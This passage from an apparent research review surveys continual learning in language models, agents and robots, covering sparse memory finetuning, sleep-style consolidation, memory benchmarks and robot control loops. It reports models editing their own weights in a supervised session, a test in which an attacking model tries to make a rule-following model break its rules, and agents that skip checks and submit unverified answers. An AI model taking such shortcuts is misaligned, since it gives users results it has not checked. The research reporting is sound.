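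The forgotten facts left a trace in the model's probabilities. The researchers tracked the log-probability that the model gave to a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model could not answer any questions about the fact at the end, but the sentence kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. Of the 327 wrong answers in those cases, 225 contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. A robot with this problem might say that the cups go in the top drawer because its owner later told it where to put the spoons. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts, and their evidence for the trace rests on one sentence per fact.

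Even the best method damaged the model. After it learned twenty facts from varied examples, its score on 100 general questions, mostly school mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The damaged model still answered 77.4% of the application and combination questions correctly with the facts in its context, compared with about 46% without them. Some of the advantage of varied examples over one repeated sentence may come from smaller updates, because training on the repeated sentence moves the weights further.

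### Generating the training material

If varied examples work better, a model could write them itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system that has a model rewrite new information as training data and then fine-tunes the model on that data.

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology apply the idea to news. Their method, Synapse, trains a model on synthetic data in two rounds, first on general text and then on answering questions. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, a separate language model writes the news articles, the questions and both right and wrong answers. The training also teaches the model to decline a question when it lacks reliable information. So that no model could have learned the answers beforehand, the researchers built ParallelEvents, a set of 41 scenarios about invented events between 2030 and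 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) introduces both Synapse and the test used to evaluate it. It reports that Synapse beat strong alternatives by more than 14.23%, and its trials include some that insert 1,536 facts. Inc. Russia gives scores with Synapse of 73.67% for Llama 3.1, against 63.32% with one of the best competing methods, and 79.07% for Gemma 3, against 53.73%. Searching an external database worked better than updating the models for exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane. That fits the proposal to keep details in a separate store and general knowledge in the weights. The researchers have not yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

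### Changing only a few weights

Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little, even to teach the model one small fact. Lin and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley built a model in which each piece of knowledge uses only a few weights. They replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each token looks up a few slots, so it uses about 33,000 weights in that layer instead of 50 million.

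Fine-tuning all the slots that a new fact touches still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some of them do general work such as helping with grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

share of the new lookups that use the slot × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of background batches (samples of ordinary pretraining text), and n is how many of them use the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that appears in all of them scores zero however often the new fact uses it, because log(1001/1001) is zero. A slot that appears in only one has its share multiplied by about 6.2. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

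The model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method. It learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. Each method used the training algorithm that suited it best, but the model still forgot less with the sparse method when all three used the same one.

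O-LoRA is also designed to keep updates apart, and it failed. But it separates new adapters from each other, while the sparse method separates new facts from what the model learned in pretraining. The general questions in Lin and colleagues' test measure how well a method protects that earlier knowledge.

Their model was built with a memory layer, which most existing models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already pretrained models. In its tests, the models adapted quickly with sparse updates and forgot little, while full fine-tuning taught them little and made them much worse at school mathematics.

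### Parts that learn at different speeds

A standard transformer has a context that changes with every token and weights that stay frozen, with nothing in between. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) adds a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the faster block can adapt to a morning's work while the slower one changes a tenth as often. Slower blocks retain knowledge longer, but a fast block can still overwrite something before the slower one has learned it.

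Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, deal with this by adding periods in which the model takes in no new data. Before a fast block changes, the system goes through these steps:

1. It computes the update for the fast block but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block.
3. It trains only those new weights, by distillation, until the model with the pending update behaves like the model without it.
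4. It applies the update and clears the extra weights that the fast block had collected earlier, which makes room for new learning.

The training text for step 3 comes from the model itself. Behrouz and colleagues also reward the student for continuing the teacher's sentences in a similar way, because they found that a student could store the knowledge without learning to use it. A second phase, called dreaming, builds on SEAL. The model writes synthetic examples about recent material, the system picks those most likely to change the weights usefully, and the model earns a reward when a copy trained on an example does better.

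In one test, models learned to translate Kalamang and then Manchu, two languages absent from their pretraining data. A model that relied only on its context lost most of its gains when it learned the languages in sequence. A model with three sleep stages scored almost as well as it had when it learned each language separately.

The results on facts allow a closer look at which part of the design helps. The researchers trained models on 200 passages and asked 974 questions about them without showing the passages again:

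| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 43.2% |
| Sleep with two memory levels | 44.3% |
| Sleep with four memory levels | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2% |

Going from two to four levels raised the score by 1.9 points, while removing the self-written examples lowered it by 10. As in the Base Labs experiment, rewriting the material mattered more than the details of how the weights changed.

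Each sleep period also uses up new weights. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building these weights into the model at the start and switching them on when needed, but the slowest block can then take in only as much as its builders left room for.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network may lose its ability to learn new tasks even if it forgets nothing. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues published the best-known evidence in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on a long series of small tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart in ImageNet photographs. The networks learned the early tasks well, but over thousands of tasks they learned each new one less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. Learning also declined in a simulated walking robot when the friction of the ground kept changing.

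Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The algorithm estimates how much each unit contributes to the next layer and regularly resets a tiny fraction of the least useful ones to new random values. It sets the reset units' outgoing weights to zero, so the network's answers hardly change, but the fresh units can learn quickly. Networks trained this way kept learning for the whole run. Dohare and colleagues concluded that to keep learning, a network needs a constant supply of randomness as well as gradient descent.

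Later work has extended the finding and tried to explain it. In 2025, Lewandowski and colleagues may have run into the same problem in their simulations. In 2026, *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* tried to forecast when a network will stop learning well. The sleep method adds new weights and clears old ones, which resembles the resets, although Behrouz and colleagues compare it to the pruning of connections in the brain. It is hard to judge from the experiments on facts whether large language models lose plasticity in the same way, because twenty updates are far too few for the effect to appear.

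### Models that edit their own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) let Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, read and change its own weights in a programming session that blocked gradients and training algorithms. They gave the model its graded answers to practice math problems, and it could run itself up to 20 times to compare its answers with and without an edit.

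Many of the model's failures came from never finishing. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times, until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. In one session, the model compared its internal activations on answers that finished and answers that did not, and found a direction u that separated them. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices of its eighth layer:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

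This raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The researchers then added a test on reserved problems before the model could submit an edit, and ran eight sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted it in the other three. The best edit raised a single setting by the same amount in every layer of one type. After that edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens and accuracy reached 63.8%.

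The gains did not accumulate over the eight sessions, although the abstract describes accuracy that "only rises". Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The model in use became more accurate because the better edits happened to come later. If session 8 had come before session 2, the model's gain would have dropped from 6.6 points to 4.0.

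According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the newspaper's automated newsroom, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a small model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, but could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. The edits taught the first model no new mathematics. They mostly stopped it from repeating itself, a fault that one small change can fix. The closest earlier work, a blog post from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supports this reading.

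In a separate test, the researchers took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which cut the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to 0%. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. Repairing a fault like this is a different task from learning something new. Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight version made no edits, and the 9-billion-weight version submitted one that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

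### How far the tests reach

The Base Labs, sparse-memory and sleep experiments used models of at most 8 billion weights, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size. It is hard to say how their results would change with scale. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights. Fan and colleagues found that only their largest model could edit itself successfully. Larger models may forget more and be better at repairing the damage, but no experiment here tests both.

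The sequences are also short. A kitchen robot that learned ten new things a day would need 3,650 updates in a year, more than 180 times as many as in the Base Labs experiment. An earlier abstract of that study, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), mentions sequences of up to 100 later facts, which would cover ten days at that rate. Lin and colleagues reached 1,000 facts, but someone had to prepare a batch of paraphrases for each one. Every update would also produce a new version of the model that its developers had not tested.

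Testing with invented facts ensures that the model didn't already know them, but it may also make learning look harder than it is. Most of the Base Labs facts contradict what the model already knows, such as a metal that melts in the cold, and models learn such facts differently from familiar ones. A fact like where an owner keeps the cups doesn't contradict anything the model knows. A bigger gap is that none of these experiments taught a model a physical movement. A language model can restate a fact about cups in 24 ways within seconds, but varied examples of how to pull open a sticking drawer have to come from real pulls or a simulator.

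## Experiments on software agents that carry experience forward

A software agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a database or a command line. Its harness can save what happened and show it to the model during later tasks. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it avoids the damage that repeated fine-tuning did in the experiments on facts. Several experiments in 2026 ran the same agents with and without saved experience to test whether it improves later work, and some also compared it with weight updates.

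### How external memory works

An agent with external memory writes, revises, retrieves and uses notes. Suppose an agent that answers questions about an online shop's database discovers that the electronics table stores prices in cents. It writes this in a note, and revises the note by correcting or deleting it when the database changes. When a question needs the note, the agent retrieves it into the model's context, and the model uses it by dividing the price by 100.

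Retrieval is simple if all the notes fit into the context. Larger stores usually convert each note into a list of numbers a, convert the current request into a list b, and return the notes with the highest similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Texts about similar things get similar lists, so the note about cents should rank high for a question about the average price of headphones. It may rank low for "Which category earned the most last year?", and without the note the agent would overstate electronics revenue a hundredfold.

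Researchers have tried at least five designs, which handle these operations differently:

| Design | Writing | Revising | What the model sees later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | The harness saves every message and tool result | None | Everything, until the context is full |
| Compaction | The harness saves everything at first | A summary replaces the older part when the context fills up | The summary and the recent messages |
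| Notepad | The model writes notes as it works | The model rewrites its own notes | All the notes |
| Retrieval store | Software extracts short statements from each step | Varies between stores | The few statements most similar to the request |
| Playbook | A model adds lessons after each task | A model keeps or drops individual lessons | The whole list of lessons |

Keeping the full history loses nothing until the context is full, but it leaves old mistakes next to their corrections. The other designs shorten the record, so they can drop something that turns out to matter.

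Resending the full history also makes the model read far more text. If each step adds s tokens and the harness resends everything, the model reads s × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. For 300 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is 45 million tokens. An agent with a 2,000-token notepad would read 0.9 million. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, the input would cost about $181 for the full history and $3.60 for the notepad. Caching narrows the gap because the beginning of a full history doesn't change between requests. If the model reads all the earlier text from the cache, the full history costs about $10, excluding charges for output and for storing text in the cache.

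Tests of recall over a long conversation do not measure learning, because they include no later task on which the system could improve. An agent could recall which column holds the prices and still run ten queries to answer every new question.

### A benchmark that separates learning from ability

*Continual Learning Bench* tests whether experience makes an agent better at later tasks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the data company Snorkel AI published the benchmark in June 2026. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of problems that share some hidden structure, which a model can't have learned in training but can work out from the earlier problems. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

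| Task | Number of problems | What an agent can discover | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Transmitters that go silent for long periods | Overlap between the reported and the true occupied frequencies |
| Fixing code | 19 bug reports from two projects | Where the main code is and how to run the tests | Solving the problem in few steps |
| Predicting patient survival | 20 sets of patient data from five studies | How the studies' differing variables correspond | Improvement over the study's average survival rate |
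| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, units and layout | Answering correctly with few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | Profit per hand |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and the effect of prices | Accuracy of the forecast |

To measure gain, the researchers ran every system twice. In the stateful run, it kept its experience from one problem to the next. In the stateless run, it started afresh each time. Because the tasks have different scales, the researchers divided the difference in reward by the most that the system could have gained:

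normalized gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

For example, on the 40 database questions, worth up to one point each, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 8.2 points without experience and 22.05 with it. It gained 13.85 of the 31.8 points still available, a normalized gain of 43.6%.

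An agent can get a high gain because it often fails without its experience, even if it does not keep improving. In the database task, the best overall system's stateless reward often fell to zero, and much of its gain came from avoiding those failures.

### A database that changes halfway

The database task tests whether an agent can abandon outdated notes as well as use good ones. The agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews in three product groups. The researchers abbreviated the column names, stored electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, and added misleading columns. The agent may run 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its reward is

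reward = 1 − (queries used / 15)

if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. An agent that has noted where everything is can answer many questions with a single query and earn 0.93.

After question 20, the researchers changed the database without telling the agent. They renamed one table and removed some of its rows, because another table had replaced it. An agent that queries the old name gets an error, so it knows that something has changed. Other changes cause no error. The electronics table gains a column with updated prices but keeps the old one, so an agent that follows its notes gets a plausible but outdated price. The date column for musical instruments also stays, but 30% of its values are missing, so a count by date comes out too low.

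Using a query to check an old note is often worthwhile. Suppose one query is enough to answer the question, and one more would always reveal an outdated note. If p is the probability that the note is outdated, the expected reward is (1 − p) × 14/15 without the check and 13/15 with it. Checking is better when p is above 1 in 14, or about 7%. The systems in the benchmark often didn't check, because they formed mistaken beliefs early and kept them even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

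### Full history against dedicated memory

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest normalized gain of the twelve systems, 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping everything works better than systems designed to manage memory. Their published totals also make it possible to work out the normalized gain on each task:

| Task | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
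|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 23% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Fixing code | 23% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Patient survival | 7% | −13% | 16% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 11% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Furniture sales | 71% | 65% | 75% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| **Average** | **25.4%** | **23.9%** | **18.2%** | **20.1%** | **20.2%** | **8.6%** |

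Claude Code uses compaction, Mem0 retrieves ten stored statements at a time, and ACE is a playbook. GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model from March 2026.

The averages support a weaker conclusion than the researchers draw. Full history clearly beat ACE, the most expensive system at $62.80 a run. But Mem0 gained as much as full history on the same model, and Claude Code was within 1.5 points of full history on Sonnet 4.6. The 95% confidence intervals for these four systems range from about ±4 to ±9 points and overlap widely. Poker accounts for much of the notepad's disadvantage with Sonnet 4.6. Without that task, the notepad's average would be about 27%, compared with 30% for full history.

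Keeping the full history also cost less than its length would suggest. A run with Sonnet 4.6 cost $30.40 with the full history and $31.50 with the notepad. Caching, which the researchers used where they could, probably explains part of this, because each rewrite of the notepad limits how much of the cache can be reused.

No system did well on every task. All six except ACE made large gains on sales forecasts, but none made much progress at poker, and only three gained anything on patient survival. Large gains don't guarantee that an agent uses its memory well. After one round of sales forecasts, an agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast no growth for the next five years. A year later it decided that it had predicted too few and forecast growth of about 16% a year. Each time, the agent gave the latest result more weight than everything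 it had seen before.

In the survival task, an agent with a notepad had already seen how earlier studies measured family history and cognitive ability. When a later study left out those variables, the agent concluded that the patient groups that depended on them "don't apply here". It gave the same three survival figures for 28 of the 36 groups and earned almost no reward. The agent had referred to its notes earlier but did not use them when it needed them.

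The researchers also divided each system's gain into stability and plasticity. They measured stability by the gain on the first problem after a task changes, such as when a poker opponent switches strategy, because that gain depends on older experience. They measured plasticity by the gain on the problems that follow, once the agent has had some feedback on the new situation. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability, while full history with the same model and Claude Code had the most plasticity. The playbook had almost no stability. The poker opponent rarely changes, and only 5 of the 120 hands come first in a stage, so the stability figures rest on few problems.

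In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's public leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench* still listed twelve systems, with slightly different numbers from the paper. Full history with Sonnet 4.6 led on reward and tied with Claude Code on gain at 24.1%, while Mem0 beat full history on GPT-5.4, 22.4% to 18.9%. The newest model listed was Claude Opus 4.7, from April. Snorkel AI's leaderboards for other benchmarks already included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results do not show how well the strongest models learn from experience. There was also no human baseline, although the company was working on one for some of the tasks.

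### Eight ways to update the same model

The benchmark did not test any system that updates its weights. In July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues compared weight updates with notes and instructions in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The model went through several stages, each with its own training examples, and they tested it on all the stages after each update.

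They measured two effects of training. Backward transfer is the average change in the score on earlier stages between the time the model finished learning them and the end of the sequence. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the average improvement on a stage before the model has trained on it, compared with the original model. If Rᵢ,ₖ is the score on stage k after training on stage i, R₀,ₖ is the original model's score and K is the number of stages, then

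backward transfer = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ (R_K,ₖ − Rₖ,ₖ), for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ (Rₖ₋₁,ₖ − R₀,ₖ), for k from 2 to K

Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| After learning task 1 | 70 | 46 | 31 |
| After learning task 2 | 62 | 80 | 28 |
| After learning task 3 | 55 | 78 | 75 |

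The score on task 1 falls from 70 to 55 and the score on task 2 falls from 80 to 78, so backward transfer is (−15 − 2)/2 = −8.5. Before the model trains on task 2, its score on that task has risen from 40 to 46. Its score on task 3 has fallen from 30 to 28, so forward transfer is (6 − 2)/2 = +2.

The eight methods come from four families:

- **Instructions and notes:** GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. ACE maintains its playbook. Neither changes the weights.
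- **Training on given answers:** One method is ordinary fine-tuning. The other, self-distillation, uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher.
- **Reinforcement learning:** GRPO has the model try each question several times and strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. SDPO trains the model to prefer the better of its own answers.
- **Compression:** Cartridges turns documents into a small block of saved activations. In-place TTT changes some weights while the model processes an input, then resets them.

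In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks. The scoring counted answers in the wrong format as failures, so some of the apparent forgetting may be lost formatting rather than lost knowledge.

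For the second test, the researchers collected facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that had not. Self-distillation did poorly this time. Its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, while GRPO learned some of the new facts without losing the old ones. But many of the changes were only in formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. When the researchers removed unclear changes and gave partial credit, most of the damage to unchanged facts disappeared, but self-distillation did not learn the new facts. GRPO and SDPO still reached about 0.22 on the last set of new facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model in SDPO's case.

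In the third test, the model predicted from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year of reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on years it had not trained on, while the accuracy of GEPA, ACE and GRPO on future years declined. But each year had only 50 test reports, and by the end of the sequence only one future year was left to test. With 50 reports, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so 62% is less than two standard errors above guessing.

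In the last test, agents worked through chains of actions in copies of web applications, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised the share of three-step chains that Qwen-32B, the larger model, completed in the email application from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0% on the same chains and to 6.7% on ten-step chains. However, the training data came from successful runs by stronger models, so Qwen3-8B was not learning from its own experience.

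Harrington and colleagues conclude that different kinds of change call for different methods. The tests give this some support, especially the contrast between learning new subjects and replacing old facts. They are weaker evidence about which method suits which change, because all the tests of weight updates used one small model, the first three trained it on 500 examples per stage, and the corrected Wikipedia test changed the verdict on self-distillation.

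### Past attempts in the context, or in the weights

Harrington and colleagues mostly trained their model on prepared data. In November, Mirtaheri and colleagues at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, published a 109-task experiment in which the agent learned only from its own attempts. The harness put these raw attempts into the context without summarizing or searching them. Its four versions differed in whether they dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones when the space ran out, and in whether they kept the best attempt from each round or only successful ones.

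The best version kept only successful attempts and stopped when the space was full. The table shows how it did in the four settings, alone and together with GRPO, which trained a LoRA adapter on the same attempts:

| Setting | Tasks | No experience | GRPO only | Past attempts in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 22 | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Suite of apps | 21 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
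| Simulated laboratory | 22 | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 44 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| **Average** | **109** | **28.8%** | **37.0%** | **49.4%** | **51.6%** |

The database was the only setting where GRPO alone did about as well as putting past attempts in the context. Adding GRPO to the context method raised the average for all four versions, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. The smaller gains are uncertain. Adding it to the best version, for example, raised the average by 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, and the agent improved in only 13 or 14 of the 20 runs. Self-distillation alone left the agent slightly worse than before, at 27.1%.

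The agent's behaviour helps to explain both the gains and their limits. With past attempts in its context, the agent looked up less information about the code, the apps and the laboratory, because the earlier attempts already contained much of it. In the final laboratory task of one run, all 16 attempts succeeded. But the agent also began to skip checks that depended on the current task. In the database setting, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first, and it made more wrong submissions.

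The same problem appeared in a task in the app setting, where the agent had to split a $119 bill between four people. In one attempt with past attempts in its context, it requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted without checking. When also trained with GRPO, it worked out the correct amount, $29.75, and read the requests back before submitting. Adding GRPO raised the number of successes on the task from 10 to 16 out of 16 attempts. The researchers think that training on rewards corrects shortcuts that the context encourages. Their data are consistent with this, but they did not test it by forcing or preventing the checks.

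The setup gave the agent more chances than it would have in most real jobs. It made 16 attempts at each task in every round, each from a fresh copy of the environment, and could then store one that worked. If an agent succeeds 28.8% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.288)¹⁶ ≈ 99.6%

An agent that gets one attempt has less than a one-in-three chance of producing a success it can save. The real tasks varied in difficulty, so the 99.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is too high for the harder ones, but the advantage of repeated attempts remains large. GRPO depends on them even more directly. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, and training strengthens the successful attempts by 0.75 and weakens the others by 0.25. With only one attempt, there is nothing to compare it with. A kitchen robot that spills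 a drawer cannot put everything back exactly as it was and pull the drawer 15 more times.

### Why weight updates won in another experiment

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite result in June in *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service". Their system runs behind an ordinary chat interface. It stores each conversation and its score in a buffer, trains a LoRA adapter on the buffer in the background, and loads the updated adapter into the running model. A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation takes 30 to 60, so training does not hold up conversations. The researchers built the system for situations where the agent gets only one attempt.

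They tested it with Qwen3-8B on 100 scenarios. In each one, the model had to follow a set of rules while another model tried up to three times to make it break one of them. The attacking model saw the result of each attempt and adjusted its next message. The table sets the results next to those from the Apple study:

| Method | Apple study: tasks not yet learned | CLaaS: scenarios not yet learned | CLaaS: all scenarios at the end |
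|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 28.8% | Not reported | 27.2% |
| Experience in context | 49.4% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning in the weights | 37.0% | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation in the weights | 27.1% | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The Apple study uses GRPO for reinforcement learning, while CLaaS uses PPO, which does not need several attempts at the same task. The 75.2% for self-distillation includes scenarios that the model had already trained on, so 61.2% is a fairer figure to compare with the Apple study. That is still more than twice the score with experience in the context.

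The content of the experience probably explains much of the difference. In the Apple study, an earlier attempt often held information that the next task needed, such as the name of a function or the location of a thermometer, and the model only had to read it. In CLaaS, each scenario had a new combination of rules, so a record of an earlier attack did not show the model how to follow them, and the attacker needed only one mistake to win.

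The two studies also put different things in the context. The best version in the Apple study kept whole successful attempts, which the model could imitate. The context in CLaaS held up to 20,000 tokens of attackers' messages, outcomes and feedback, but none of the model's own replies. The model therefore had no example of a good answer, and the hostile messages may even have made its task harder. Fallah and colleagues did not test a context with successful replies, so their result does not rule out that one would have worked.

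The two studies also differed in what self-distillation taught the model. In both, the teacher was a slowly changing copy of the model that saw extra information. In CLaaS, this was feedback that a user's message was an attack and that the system's rules took priority, which is close to the general skill the task requires. In the Apple study, it was usually a successful attempt at the same task. Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that the teacher learned from this that it could skip looking things up, and passed that shortcut on to the student.

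CLaaS also used each conversation for many updates. With self-distillation, the final success rate was 45.3% when each conversation stayed in the buffer for one update, and 75.2% when it stayed for up to 50. Much of the result therefore came from reuse, though even one update per conversation beat the 24.1% achieved with context. Another reinforcement learning method improved with reuse up to 25 updates but collapsed at 50, because the model had changed too much since it produced the old conversations.

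An experiment that gave both systems the same tasks, the same number of attempts and successful examples in the context could show how much each of these differences matters. Both studies used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and larger models may make better use of a long record.

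## Experiments on robots that act in a closed loop

A robot's surroundings keep changing while its model computes, and the robot cannot start again from a fresh copy of the task after a mistake, as a software agent can. Most robot experiments therefore test whether a policy with fixed weights can use sensor readings to correct its movements, which is a narrower question than those studied in experiments on memory or learning.

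### One control cycle

Most robot models follow the design of RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. RT-2 received a camera image and an instruction such as "move coke can to Taylor Swift", and returned numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opened. The robot moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*).

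Newer vision-language-action models usually return a whole action chunk instead of one command. The newsletter Construction Physics uses π0.5 as its example, a widely used model with public weights that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. If the kitchen robot used a policy of this kind to open a drawer, one cycle would go as follows:

1. The cameras take pictures, often one of the whole scene and one from the wrist, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position.
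2. The network converts the pictures, the instruction and the joint positions into tokens and processes them together.
3. It produces an action chunk. For an arm with seven joints and a gripper, 50 commands come to 400 numbers. Many policies start with 400 random numbers and refine them in several passes.
4. The robot's software sends the commands to the motor controllers one at a time.
5. Each motor controller compares the target for its joint with the measured position and adjusts the motor.
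6. Before the chunk runs out, or when it does, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again.

The layers run at very different speeds, and the exact rates depend on the robot:

| Layer | Typical rate | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model | 1 to 10 times a second | Pictures, instruction, joint positions |
| Commands from the chunk | 15 to 50 a second | Nothing new until the next chunk |
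| Motor controllers | Several hundred to 1,000 times a second | Joint positions and speeds |

A common rule for the motor controllers is

torque = K₁ × (target position − measured position) − K₂ × measured speed

The first term corrects the joint in proportion to the error, and the second slows it down so it does not overshoot. Suppose the drawer takes 20 seconds to open, the model runs twice a second, the chunks supply 50 commands a second and the motor controllers run 1,000 times a second. The robot then makes 20,000 corrections to each joint but looks at the drawer only 40 times.

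### Models that also predict video

A policy built on a vision-language model learns how objects move mainly from robot demonstrations, which are slow to collect. For RT-2, people steered 13 robots by remote control over 17 months to record more than 130,000 examples, according to Lee. A world-action model starts from a network that already predicts video. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes one version, joint prediction, in which a single policy produces both the coming images and the actions:

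(next images, next actions) = π(current image, instruction)

Another approach uses inverse dynamics, which works out the action that would turn the current image into a given later one. If the predicted video shows the drawer ten centimetres further out, inverse dynamics gives the pull that would move it there.

Video is far more plentiful than robot data, so most of the training can happen without a robot. Video prediction accounts for over 95% of the computation used to train FLUX 3, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026). The company mimic robotics used an early version of that model to build a controller, which it has tested with the carmaker Audi. Mimic robotics claims that the controller can learn the easier tasks from as little as 30 minutes of robot data, where earlier methods needed 30 hours or more.

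Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (September 2026) introduced a world-action model with 7 billion weights and claimed the highest success rate on RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's benchmark of 120 simulated tasks. The model later ranked sixth on NVIDIA's leaderboard, with 515 successes in 1,200 trials, or 43%. Praxis-1, a world-action model from the video company Runway, ranked fifth with 46%. Both models failed in more than half of their trials, even though the simulator leaves out the friction and worn parts of a real kitchen.

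Predicting video also takes computing time that the robot could spend on reacting. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this prediction optional. Its model, with 6 billion weights, can predict the coming images, the three-dimensional shape of the scene and the identity of the objects along with the actions. Yan, Liu and colleagues randomly left out some of these during training, so the same weights can also produce actions alone when the robot needs to react quickly. On real two-armed tasks, they report that the full version did up to two to six times as well as the strongest competitor, while running faster than π0.5.

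### What force and touch sensing add

A robot can use the current in its motors, force sensors in its joints or wrist, or touch sensors in its fingertips to detect how hard it is pushing or whether an object is slipping. Pictures and joint positions do not measure these directly.

Force readings can reveal errors too small for a camera to detect. Suppose a robot is sliding a tray into a narrow slot, and a picture 224 pixels wide covers 60 cm of the counter. Each pixel covers 2.7 mm, so a tray that is 1 mm out of line is off by less than half a pixel. If the arm has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the same error presses the tray against the side of the slot with 2 newtons. A sensor that can detect 0.1 newtons would register an error of 0.05 mm. A camera on the wrist captures more detail, but the gripper and the tray often block its view at the moment of contact.

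Touch matters most for the strength of a grip. Two fingers hold a cup as long as

2 × friction coefficient × grip force ≥ mass × 9.8

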